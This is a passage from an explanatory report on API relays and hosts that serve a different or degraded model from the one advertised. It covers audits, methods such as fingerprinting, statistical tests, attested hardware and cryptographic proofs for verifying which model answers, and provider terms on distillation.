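Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, first looked for relays in 2,113 papers with public code from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 went through an unofficial service. The team then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until no new services turned up. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable public identity ran 15 of the services.

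The team chose three popular services, which it calls A, E and H, and tested eight models at each between September and December 2025. It compared the answers from each of these 24 endpoints with the fingerprints of 60 known models. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from its fingerprint.

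| Model sold | Service | Closest match | Price relative to the official price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A | Gemini-2.5-flash | About 7.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | E | Gemini-2.5-flash | About 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 | About 0.62 |
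| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | About 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | H | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.80 |

In four of the eleven cases, the closest match officially costs more than the model on sale. A relay wouldn't save money by serving GPT-5 to a customer who ordered GPT-5-mini. It may have routed several model names to one model for convenience, or the fingerprint may have misidentified the model.

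To measure the fingerprints' error rate, the team built six test endpoints. Three served the model they claimed, and three copied substitutions from the table, such as GLM-4-9B served as GPT-5. The method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance errors can't explain eleven mismatches. But the team knew which models it had installed, and all of them were among the 60 with fingerprints. A real relay may use a model outside the collection, and the method would then return the closest known model. A relay may also add hidden instructions that change how the correct model writes.

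The endpoints sold as GPT-5 at services A and E were matched to GLM-4-9B by their fingerprints, but they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a 2025 mathematics contest. A model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have done that. Qwen2.5-7B, which is close to it in size, scored 3.33% on the same contest when the team tested it directly. The match was also loose, since the two endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 units from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint, whereas the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own. The relays may have used a stronger model that wasn't in the collection, or sent different kinds of question to different models. In either case, the evidence that customers didn't get ordinary GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they got GLM-4-9B.

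The match between service H's GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B is more plausible, because the two models score similarly on some tests. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen scored 42.93% and the official GPT-4o-mini 44.61%, so a customer who tested the relay with only those questions would probably not have noticed a difference. The scores were further apart on the mathematics contest, at 3.33% for Qwen and 14.44% for GPT-4o-mini.

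The team also tested whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, without trying to identify the model. The test found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between a relay and the official API. This supports the general finding that many of these endpoints behaved differently, but it can't show why.

### The right fingerprint and the wrong answers

The largest loss of quality came from endpoints that matched Gemini-2.5-flash on the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the endpoints at the three relays averaged about 37%. On a test of legal reasoning, they scored 40 to 43 points below Google's model.

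Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. That is probably not the whole explanation. DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, scored about 73% on the same medical questions through its official API. It is a different model, but its score suggests that a good model can do much better than 37% without reasoning.

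The three relays also failed in almost the same way. Their answers matched the official API's in being right or wrong on 49.57% to 49.65% of questions, a difference of about one question out of 1,273. Three sellers cutting costs independently would be unlikely to get such similar results. They may all have bought from one supplier, or a shared fault may have cut the answers short or spoiled their format. No explanation from the sellers has been published, because the team didn't ask them for one in case the warning led them to change the service during the audit.

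### Does a higher price help?

The prices follow a less consistent pattern than the audit team suggests. Service A charged the full official GPT-5 price for a model that didn't behave like GPT-5. It also charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash while apparently serving Gemini-2.5-flash. The team describes this as a premium for a cheaper model, but its own price list shows a higher official price for Gemini-2.5-flash than for Gemini-2.0-flash. Service A also sold Gemini-2.5-flash under its proper name for less than it charged for Gemini-2.0-flash.

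The team found no significant relation between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints (p = 0.49). It concludes that this refutes the idea that more expensive relays are more faithful, but 24 endpoints from three sellers are too few to refute it. Still, the result gives customers no reason to rely on price as a sign of faithfulness.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a somewhat better test in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays and asked questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. A low price may therefore be a warning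 sign, but paying the official price doesn't guarantee that a buyer gets the real model.

### Services that change from week to week

The worst relay in that study answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for Anthropic's API. Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine differed from the official API both times, five only the first time, and two only the second.

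One relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell 25 points behind it in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. The relay may have started sending some of its traffic to an older model.

Hidden instructions are another possible cause of poor scores. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly with an instruction about when to refuse, and 20 of 40 after the team removed it. Several relays seem to add long instructions. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 input tokens, two relays reported 4,416. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens on identical requests. The team could check the account balance at one of the five, which had charged for the extra tokens. That relay may have sent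 additional text to the model or inflated the count.

Lin's team found equally large differences between resellers. The team trained a classifier to recognise each model from its answers. It identified 97% of official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. Of the nine resellers that offered the model, five had a share of 89% or more, and the other four ranged from 13% to 71%. These figures don't directly measure the share of requests that went to another model, since a changed setting could also cause the classifier to make mistakes. One reseller also charged $11.09 for GPT-4o use that should have cost $6.81 at its own published prices.

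The CISPA audit by Zhang and colleagues found mismatches at 11 of 24 endpoints, and Wu's team found differences at 9 of 20 relays. Neither rate is an estimate for the whole market. Zhang's team chose popular services, while Wu's left out any relay that required cryptocurrency or had no English website, which excludes much of the Chinese trade. Both teams also counted differences that could have innocent causes.

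They could also have missed real substitution. In Wu's simulations, the test flagged only 4% of cases in which GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, replaced GPT-6 Astra on a quarter of requests.

### Hosts of open-weight models

Companies that host open-weight models are easier to check, because an auditor can download the weights and compare. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that were distributed differently from those produced by Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, while every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.

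Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But the sample answers suggest that Perplexity's text was less varied, which a changed sampling setting could also cause. The team didn't share its results with the companies before publication, so the paper contains no replies from them.

In October 2026, Parikh instead tested which known model each endpoint most resembled. He checked 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models through OpenRouter, for $7.20 in total, and 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four was a clear substitution. It was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but it gave answers like Gemma 4's, called itself Gemma 4, and charged for the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use.

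The other three mismatches are less clear. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 resembled the older Kimi K2, but its answers also fitted Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off. The remaining two endpoints, for a Mistral and a DeepSeek model, resembled different models on different days. The Mistral endpoint belonged to Mistral itself, which has less reason than a reseller to misrepresent its own model.

The eleven failures Gao found and the 92 matches Parikh found are compatible, since a host can serve the right model in a slightly different way. In Parikh's data, 18 endpoints matched the right model but answered differently from other hosts of it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs that offered the same model, and attributed the differences to compression and the software that runs the model. *DiFR* (2025), which compared hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, cautions that a large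 difference may reflect heavy compression or just a different way of formatting the conversation.

Customers may care about these differences even when nobody has deceived them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts of the same model differ in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors. The researchers run a service that chooses between hosts, so they benefit from the conclusion that the choice matters. But *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that quality also differs between hosts, and that the best choice depends on the task and changes over time.

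Outright substitution therefore looks rare among the hosts on OpenRouter and much more common among unofficial relays. OpenRouter lists each host by name alongside others selling the same model, and anyone can compare them for a few dollars. A relay that sells Claude or GPT can close and reopen under another name. The rate of partial substitution is unknown for both groups. According to *API-TAIL*, existing tests that allow for honest differences between hosts can't detect a 10% substitution rate with 200 requests.

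### Undisclosed base models

Some companies do the reverse and present another developer's model, or a modified version of it, as their own. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned Llama model that he called the world's top open-source model. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores with the published weights. A version that Shumer offered through an API did better, and some users alleged that it was passing their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

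Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive supplied the training data, later said that a bug had inflated some of the scores, and denied that the API had ever used Claude. Some of the evidence that it had was only that the model called itself Claude. The published weights can't settle the dispute either, since they don't show which model the API was running.

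The case of Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, is clearer because the company confirmed the facts. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, Cursor acknowledged that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to create the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

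If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as went into the base model, and Composer 2 was much more than a relabeled Kimi. But the proportion doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from each company. Customers also had reasons to want to know the model's origin, for instance if their employer restricts Chinese models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same base again for Composer 2.5.

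Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. Parikh found that Palmyra X5's one-word answers were much closer to Qwen3 235B's than to those of any other model tested, and that Qwen3's were closest to Palmyra's. This makes a shared origin plausible but doesn't prove it, since similar training data could also make two models answer alike. Writer does say that the successor, Palmyra x6, is based on GLM-5.2.

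### Who bears the cost

Customers lose most when they can't judge the answer themselves. One MedQA question concerns a patient in labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her. The correct answer is to treat her and transfer her after a written request. Gemini-2.5-flash chose it in all three attempts through Google's API, but requests for that model through the relays returned the same wrong answer all nine times. A patient or clinic using such a service would have no reason to suspect the relay.

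Researchers may publish results about a model they never tested. The CISPA team didn't establish that any of the 187 papers is wrong, and it withheld their titles because no rule at the time required researchers to check an endpoint. Its illustrative estimate is that repeating the experiments in 30% of the papers would cost between $115,000 and $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. The greater harm could be to later work that relied on the results. Some experiments can't be repeated exactly because four of the 17 services have closed.

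Testing a model through a relay can make it look safer or less safe than it is. The CISPA team used known methods of getting models to answer harmful requests and rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Under one method, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the relays about 0.67, so a researcher using a relay would have thought the model safer than it was. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 officially, but both scores are so close to zero that the difference means little in practice.

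Developers can also be blamed for the faults of services that other companies run under their models' names. Anyone who judged Google's model by the relays' MedQA scores would think it barely usable. The same can happen to open-weight models in public comparisons. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve compressed versions without saying so. Visitors' votes would then reflect the host's compression as well as the developer's model.

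## How can a customer check which model is answering?

A customer can compare a seller's answers with those of the genuine model. This needs no help from the seller but gives only statistical evidence. A seller that cooperates can also supply evidence of what it ran, which can be much stronger.

### Names, labels and benchmarks

The label in a response and the name a model gives for itself are both unreliable evidence of which model is answering. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that responses from Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini identified it as GPT-4, and that responses from Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind, Google's laboratory.

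A single benchmark score is also weak evidence of which model is answering. Cai and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters at full precision and with its weights compressed to 8 bits. On a broad test of knowledge, the full-precision version scored 78.2% and the compressed version 77.8%. On hard science questions, the compressed version scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%. A large drop would be more informative, but a seller could blame it on undisclosed sampling settings. A dishonest seller can also recognise the questions of a well-known benchmark and send only those to the genuine model.

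### Matching answers to a library of models

LLMmap, which Zhang and colleagues used in the CISPA audit of relays, identifies a model by asking questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, whatever instructions the seller has added. Pasquini and colleagues chose eight questions from about 50 candidates by searching for a combination that worked well. Some candidates asked who created the model, some mixed several languages in one message, and some requested something harmful, because models refuse in characteristic words.

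The customer sends the eight questions, and a program turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network combines the eight lists into one signature, and the program finds the most similar signature in a library of known models. To keep a seller's settings from affecting the signature, the researchers trained the network on 42 models, each running under 75 combinations of instructions, sampling settings and surrounding software. They tested it on combinations they had not used in training.

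The program identified the right model 91% of the time. A simpler version that could choose only among the 42 models reached 95%. When the researchers added a model to the library without retraining the network, as a customer would after a new release, the program identified that model 81% of the time. A separate check for models missing from the library was right in just over 82% of cases.

Altered copies are harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues tested LLMmap on altered copies of six models. At a false positive rate of 3%, it recognised between 39% and 76% of each model's copies. Some of these copies had modified weights, and others only had different instructions or received reworded questions.

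A seller can also look for the questions customers use to identify a model. When Pasquini's team replaced answers that named a developer or contained a refusal, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. A customer can respond by changing the questions. Even randomly chosen ordinary requests identify a model fairly well if there are enough of them.

### Comparing two sets of answers

With model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, a customer checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, without trying to name a substitute. She sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the seller and to a source she trusts, such as the provider's own API or a downloaded copy of the weights. She then measures how far apart the answers are with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If y and y′ are answers from the trusted source, and z and z′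 are answers from the seller to the same prompt, then

D² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

E is the average over many pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues define k as the number of positions where two answers have the same character or token. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers are as similar across the two sets as within each set, so D² is zero. Gao and colleagues call D² the MMD, while *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) uses that name for the distance D.

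Suppose the prompt asks for a colour in one word. The genuine model says "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while the substitute says each half the time. Two answers from the genuine model agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two from the substitute agree with probability 0.5, as do one from each. So

D² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance. The customer can find out how much with a permutation test:

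1. She calculates D² for the two sets of answers.
2. She shuffles all the answers together, deals them into two new sets at random, and calculates D² again.
3. She repeats the shuffle about 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which D² was at least as large as in the original sets.

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a D² at least as large as the original, the p-value is 1.2%, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

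With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as compressed weights and watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%. Among 13 models, it detected every swap except some within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from the 70-billion-parameter one 75% of the time. Auditing a commercial endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

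Cai and colleagues got much weaker results for compressed weights. On smaller models, the test usually detected 8-bit weights about 5% of the time, which was also its false positive rate. Gao's figure includes 4-bit weights and watermarks, which probably change the text more, so the results aren't directly comparable. Cai's team also trained classifiers to distinguish compressed models from the originals by their writing. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy.

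*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to agents. The auditor puts an agent in standard situations and compares how often it picks each tool. This may suit customers of coding agents better than comparing prose.

### When only one answer in ten is substituted

A seller that substitutes only some requests is much harder to catch this way. If it sends a share ρ of requests to the cheaper model, its average answer moves only that fraction of the way towards the cheaper model's, so the distance D shrinks to ρD and D² to ρ²D². In the colour example, if the seller substitutes one request in ten, its answers are 68% "red" and 32% "blue". D falls from 0.28 to 0.028, and D² from 0.08 to 0.0008.

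Chance differences between samples shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so to detect a distance ten times smaller, the customer needs about 100 times as many answers, or 25,000 instead of 250. Gao's most expensive audit would then cost $93 instead of 93 cents. In a simulation with a large Llama model, Cai and colleagues also found small distances hard to detect. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the seller no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

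A customer can do better by looking for individual answers that the genuine model would hardly ever give. If a substituted answer gives itself away with probability q, the number of requests needed to see at least one such answer, with a probability δ of missing them all, is about

m = ln(1/δ) / (ρq)

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried this on a very small Qwen model that was sometimes replaced by a 4-bit version. On one type of prompt, q was 0.42. With ρ at 10% and δ at 5%, the formula gives 72 requests. On another type, q was only 0.06, close to the rate at which genuine answers looked suspicious, so that type was useless. The formula also gives only the number of requests needed to get one suspicious answer. If 5% of genuine answers looked suspicious, 72 of them would include three or four, so the customer would need a larger sample to see an excess.

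Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. A model may give the same wrong answer to an obscure question every time, while a cheaper one gives a different answer. In tests on 16 endpoints, their method caught all 155 of the substitutions that would have saved a seller money, with no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. In simulations, it caught 95% of sellers that used a different model for 15% of requests. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once somebody has recorded the genuine model's answers. Fang's team can also write new questions, which makes it harder for sellers to recognise the test.

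*API-TAIL* reports detecting when a different model answers 10% of requests. The test takes a few hundred requests and raised no more false alarms than expected on 26 honest endpoints. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely it would be to write each answer, then looks for unusually unlikely ones. The API charges are only cents, but the auditor needs the model's weights.

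### Comparing token probabilities

When an API returns token probabilities, the customer can compare those as well as the text. She runs the advertised open-weight model on her own machine, gives it the same prompt, and sets both models to always choose the most likely token. She then compares the log-probabilities of the tokens that appear in both outputs. If her copy gives a token 90% and the seller's gives it 84%, the log-probabilities are −0.11 and −0.17. One such gap means little, but consistent gaps over hundreds of tokens would suggest different weights.

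Cai's team also saw small discrepancies between genuine copies of a model when they ran on different types of graphics processor or in different programs. They still consider this the strongest test that uses software alone, because it can reveal compression and small version changes. Partial substitution should also be less of a problem, since each answer comes with its own numbers and the customer doesn't have to average over all the answers.

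The test shares some weaknesses with the others. The customer needs the weights, which rules out Claude and the closed GPT models, and the seller has to return the probabilities. A seller that recognises a test prompt can still answer it with the genuine model.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields the programs and data inside it from the machine's owner. When the service starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and, if the operator sets this up, of the model's weights. A hash is a short code that changes if the files change. The chip signs the hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Customers can compare the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the one they expect. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors can run AI models this way.

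Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100. With 64 requests at once, the processor produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and the first token arrived after 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. Commercial services usually handle many requests together, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Providers have to install suitable hardware and agree to publish attestations.

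The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. She also needs to know the model's correct hash, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but the developer has to publish for a closed one. Her encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area, or the seller could show her an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

### Mathematical proofs

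A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check a model's calculation without relying on a chip maker's honesty. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When it sends an answer, it includes a proof that the committed model carried out the calculation. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

Producing such proofs has been slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

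*Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Part of the improvement comes from a faster processor, and Sable doesn't yet keep the weights secret. At its rate, proving a text of 1,000 tokens would take

32 billion × 1,000 × (0.48 to 0.75) picoseconds ≈ 15 to 24 seconds

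This is still too slow for every request, but it is fast enough for occasional checks.

Older estimates make the method look slower than it is. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculated in *TOPLOC* that zkLLM would need about 41 days of computing for one 2,000-token answer, because they multiplied the time for one run by 2,000. According to *Sable*'s figures, the 803 seconds they used for part of that run already covers about 2,000 tokens, so their estimate seems to count much of the same work 2,000 times.

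A valid proof may also be for a slightly different model from the advertised one. Many proof systems use whole numbers, while models normally run on floating-point numbers, so the model has to be converted first. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tested models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had to adjust its conversion before the converted model agreed with the original.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to avoid this by proving what a commercial service ran, including its hidden instructions and reasoning. Anyone with an ordinary computer could check the proof, which would not reveal the weights or even the number of layers. The proof would tie together the customer's request, the visible answer and the model, so it would not match if a relay had changed the request or switched the model. The customer could therefore receive the proof through a relay without having to trust the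 relay.

Providers don't have to prove every answer. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider commits to a model and stores about one kilobyte for each token it writes. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and demands a proof only after receiving an answer, so the provider can't know when it answers which requests it will have to prove. If it uses a different model for one request in ten and every proof is conclusive, the chance that 29 audits all miss the substitution is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. The customer in the earlier example, who compared text, needed 25,000 answers.

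### Rerunning the calculation

Auditors who have a model's weights can check an answer by running the model themselves, but they can't just generate the answer again and compare the words, because tiny rounding differences can change one token and then everything after it. *DiFR* cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

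TOPLOC checks the numbers inside the model instead. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The auditor feeds the finished text to a trusted copy of the model and compares its values with the record, allowing for small rounding errors. Checking the answer is faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens together. In Ong's tests, TOPLOC distinguished every altered model and prompt from the genuine ones without a false alarm, but it detected 8-bit weights only by a small margin.

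A matching record shows only that the advertised model could have processed the text. A seller could have a cheap model write the answer and then run the advertised one over it to produce the record. According to *DiFR*, models often process finished text three to five times as fast as they write it, so this could still save the seller money.

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, closes this gap by checking how the seller chose each token. The seller and auditor agree on a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. For each possible token i, the model's score ℓᵢ and the random number gᵢ give

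zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where T is the temperature. The model chooses the token with the highest z. The auditor repeats the calculation for each position in the seller's text and measures how far the seller's token falls below the highest z. Suppose "cat" has ℓ = 5.0 and g = 0.2, "dog" has ℓ = 4.6 and g = 1.1, and T is 1. "Dog" wins by 5.7 to 5.2, so a seller that wrote "cat" gets a discrepancy of 0.5. Honest sellers and auditors agreed on more than 98% of tokens, and the method separated 4-bit from full-precision weights almost perfectly with 300 tokens.

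| Method | What a successful check shows | Measured overhead | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware (Cai and colleagues) | The expected software and weights ran in a protected processor | 3–15% fewer tokens per second | The chip maker and the published hash |
| zkLLM | The committed model did the calculation | 388 seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model | The link between the commitment and the advertised model |
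| TOPLOC | The model could have processed this text | 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider, 81 milliseconds for the auditor | An auditor with the weights, and the seller's word that the model wrote the text |
| Token-DiFR | The model would have chosen nearly all of these tokens | None for the provider, plus one run over the text for the auditor | An auditor with the weights |

Other researchers are trying to get some of the strength of a proof with computing overhead closer to TOPLOC's. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to its whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only part of it to the customer. The method is faster than a full proof because it relies on the weaker assumption that different models have distinguishable internal values. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues,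 2026) reports a method that adds less than 1% to the running time of a Llama 2 model, with a check that needs no graphics processor.

### Tests from the models' developers

Developers of open-weight models have published tests for other companies' hosting services. Moonshot AI built one after finding that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. *DiFR* reports that some hosts were only 61–72% similar to the reference on that test's measure of tool use.

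Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6. The first test checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores that users reported. A version of this test, documented in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, sends forbidden values and checks that the host rejects them. The other tests cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, long mathematical answers, tool use and programming. The long answers can expose compressed weights and memory faults that short ones miss. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

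MiniMax publishes a similar tool for its M2 model. According to EvalScope, a host that runs the model correctly should make the expected decisions about using tools 98% of the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* also lists a guide to checking copies of the company's open-weight models.

These tools are more useful for finding faults than for catching a determined cheat. They mostly measure performance, and a host could recognise the public questions and handle them differently. Moonshot and MiniMax also sell access to their own models and benefit if rival hosts look unreliable. Outsiders can repeat most of Moonshot's tests, but it hasn't released the programming test.

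### What a careful customer can do today

A customer can best test a cheaper seller if she can also buy from the official API. She can choose 20 to 25 prompts from her own work, collect about ten answers to each from both sources, and run the permutation test. A seller is less likely to recognise private prompts than a public benchmark, but may notice the repetition, so the customer should spread them among ordinary requests over several days. Adding obscure factual questions would make her more likely to notice partial substitution.

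If a customer repeats the test every week and treats any p-value below 5% as an alarm, she has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the seller is honest. A threshold of 0.1% reduces that to about 5%. A seller can also change models after passing a test, so a good result covers only the period she tested.

Many relay customers can't buy from the official API, so they would need someone else to collect genuine answers from it. For open-weight models, a customer with suitable hardware can use Token-DiFR without the host's help by requesting the most likely token every time, so that no token is chosen at random.

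Even the right model can give poor answers if the seller runs it badly. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) discusses a mathematics test on which hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored between 36.7% and 93.3%. The lowest score came from a company that openly sells heavily compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because its older software ignored the customer's setting for reasoning effort and always used medium. After Microsoft fixed this, the score rose to 93.3%.

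The developer's own service can fail too. *DiFR* describes a fault at Anthropic that for weeks stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and made obvious syntax errors in code. Checking the weights would not have revealed the fault, which was in how the service chose tokens. Customers who regularly ran a few tasks with known answers could have noticed the decline, even if they couldn't tell what caused it.

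## What do terms of service and the law forbid?

A provider that knows who collected its model's answers, or a customer with good evidence that a relay switched models, can get compensation only with a legal claim against someone a court can reach. Providers' claims against distillation are weaker than the word "theft" suggests. Model substitution is closer to ordinary cheating, which the law has long dealt with, but the people cheated often have difficulty suing.

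### What the providers' terms say

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its API, forbid customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also may not resell the service without approval, or help anyone else do either of these things. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) have a similar rule.

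By contrast, DeepSeek's API terms (2025) expressly let customers use outputs for "training other models (such as model distillation)". Other Chinese developers' models come with more restrictions. The American data company Databricks sells access to Moonshot's Kimi models on terms that forbid using them, or their outputs, to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" a competing system.

| Provider | Training a competing model | Resale | Regions | Outputs |
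|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Forbidden | Only with Anthropic's express approval | Supported regions only | Customer owns them |
| OpenAI | Forbidden, except to fine-tune OpenAI's own models | No reselling of accounts or API keys | Supported countries only | Customer owns them |
| Google | Forbidden | Covered by Google's separate general API terms | Available regions only | Google "won't claim ownership" |
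| DeepSeek | Allowed | API keys must not be shared | No guarantee of availability everywhere | Customer receives any rights DeepSeek has |

OpenAI's ownership clause also appears in the version dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

It isn't always clear which models count as competitors. OpenAI lets customers train models that mainly classify or organise data, if they keep those models to themselves. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows tools for summarising text or recognising sentiment, but not general chatbots. It also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how a developer would normally train a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels. Anthropic presumably means only competing models, but a small company can't be sure.

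Customers own the outputs but can't freely train on them. The ownership clauses only establish that the provider won't claim the text, and the customer separately promises not to use it in certain ways. Similarly, someone who buys a car and promises the seller never to race it owns the car, but breaks the promise by racing it. If they sell the car, the new owner hasn't made that promise.

The regional rules are also partly meant to prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives distillation as one reason for banning foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A regional rule is easier to enforce than a training rule, because the provider only has to show who owns the customer, not what the customer did with the answers.

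### Licences for open-weight models

The licences that come with downloadable weights vary more. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compares several of them. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped that rule but required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama". Cohere's policy for Aya Expanse bars commercial use of the model's outputs as synthetic training data. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

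Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is aimed at companies that host the model. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 as a cloud service.

These licences may bind fewer people than they appear to. A copyright licence gives permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that model weights may be purely functional numbers, which copyright doesn't protect. In that case there would be no copyright to license. The document could still bind someone who had agreed to it as a contract, but not someone who got the weights elsewhere.

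### Who made the promise?

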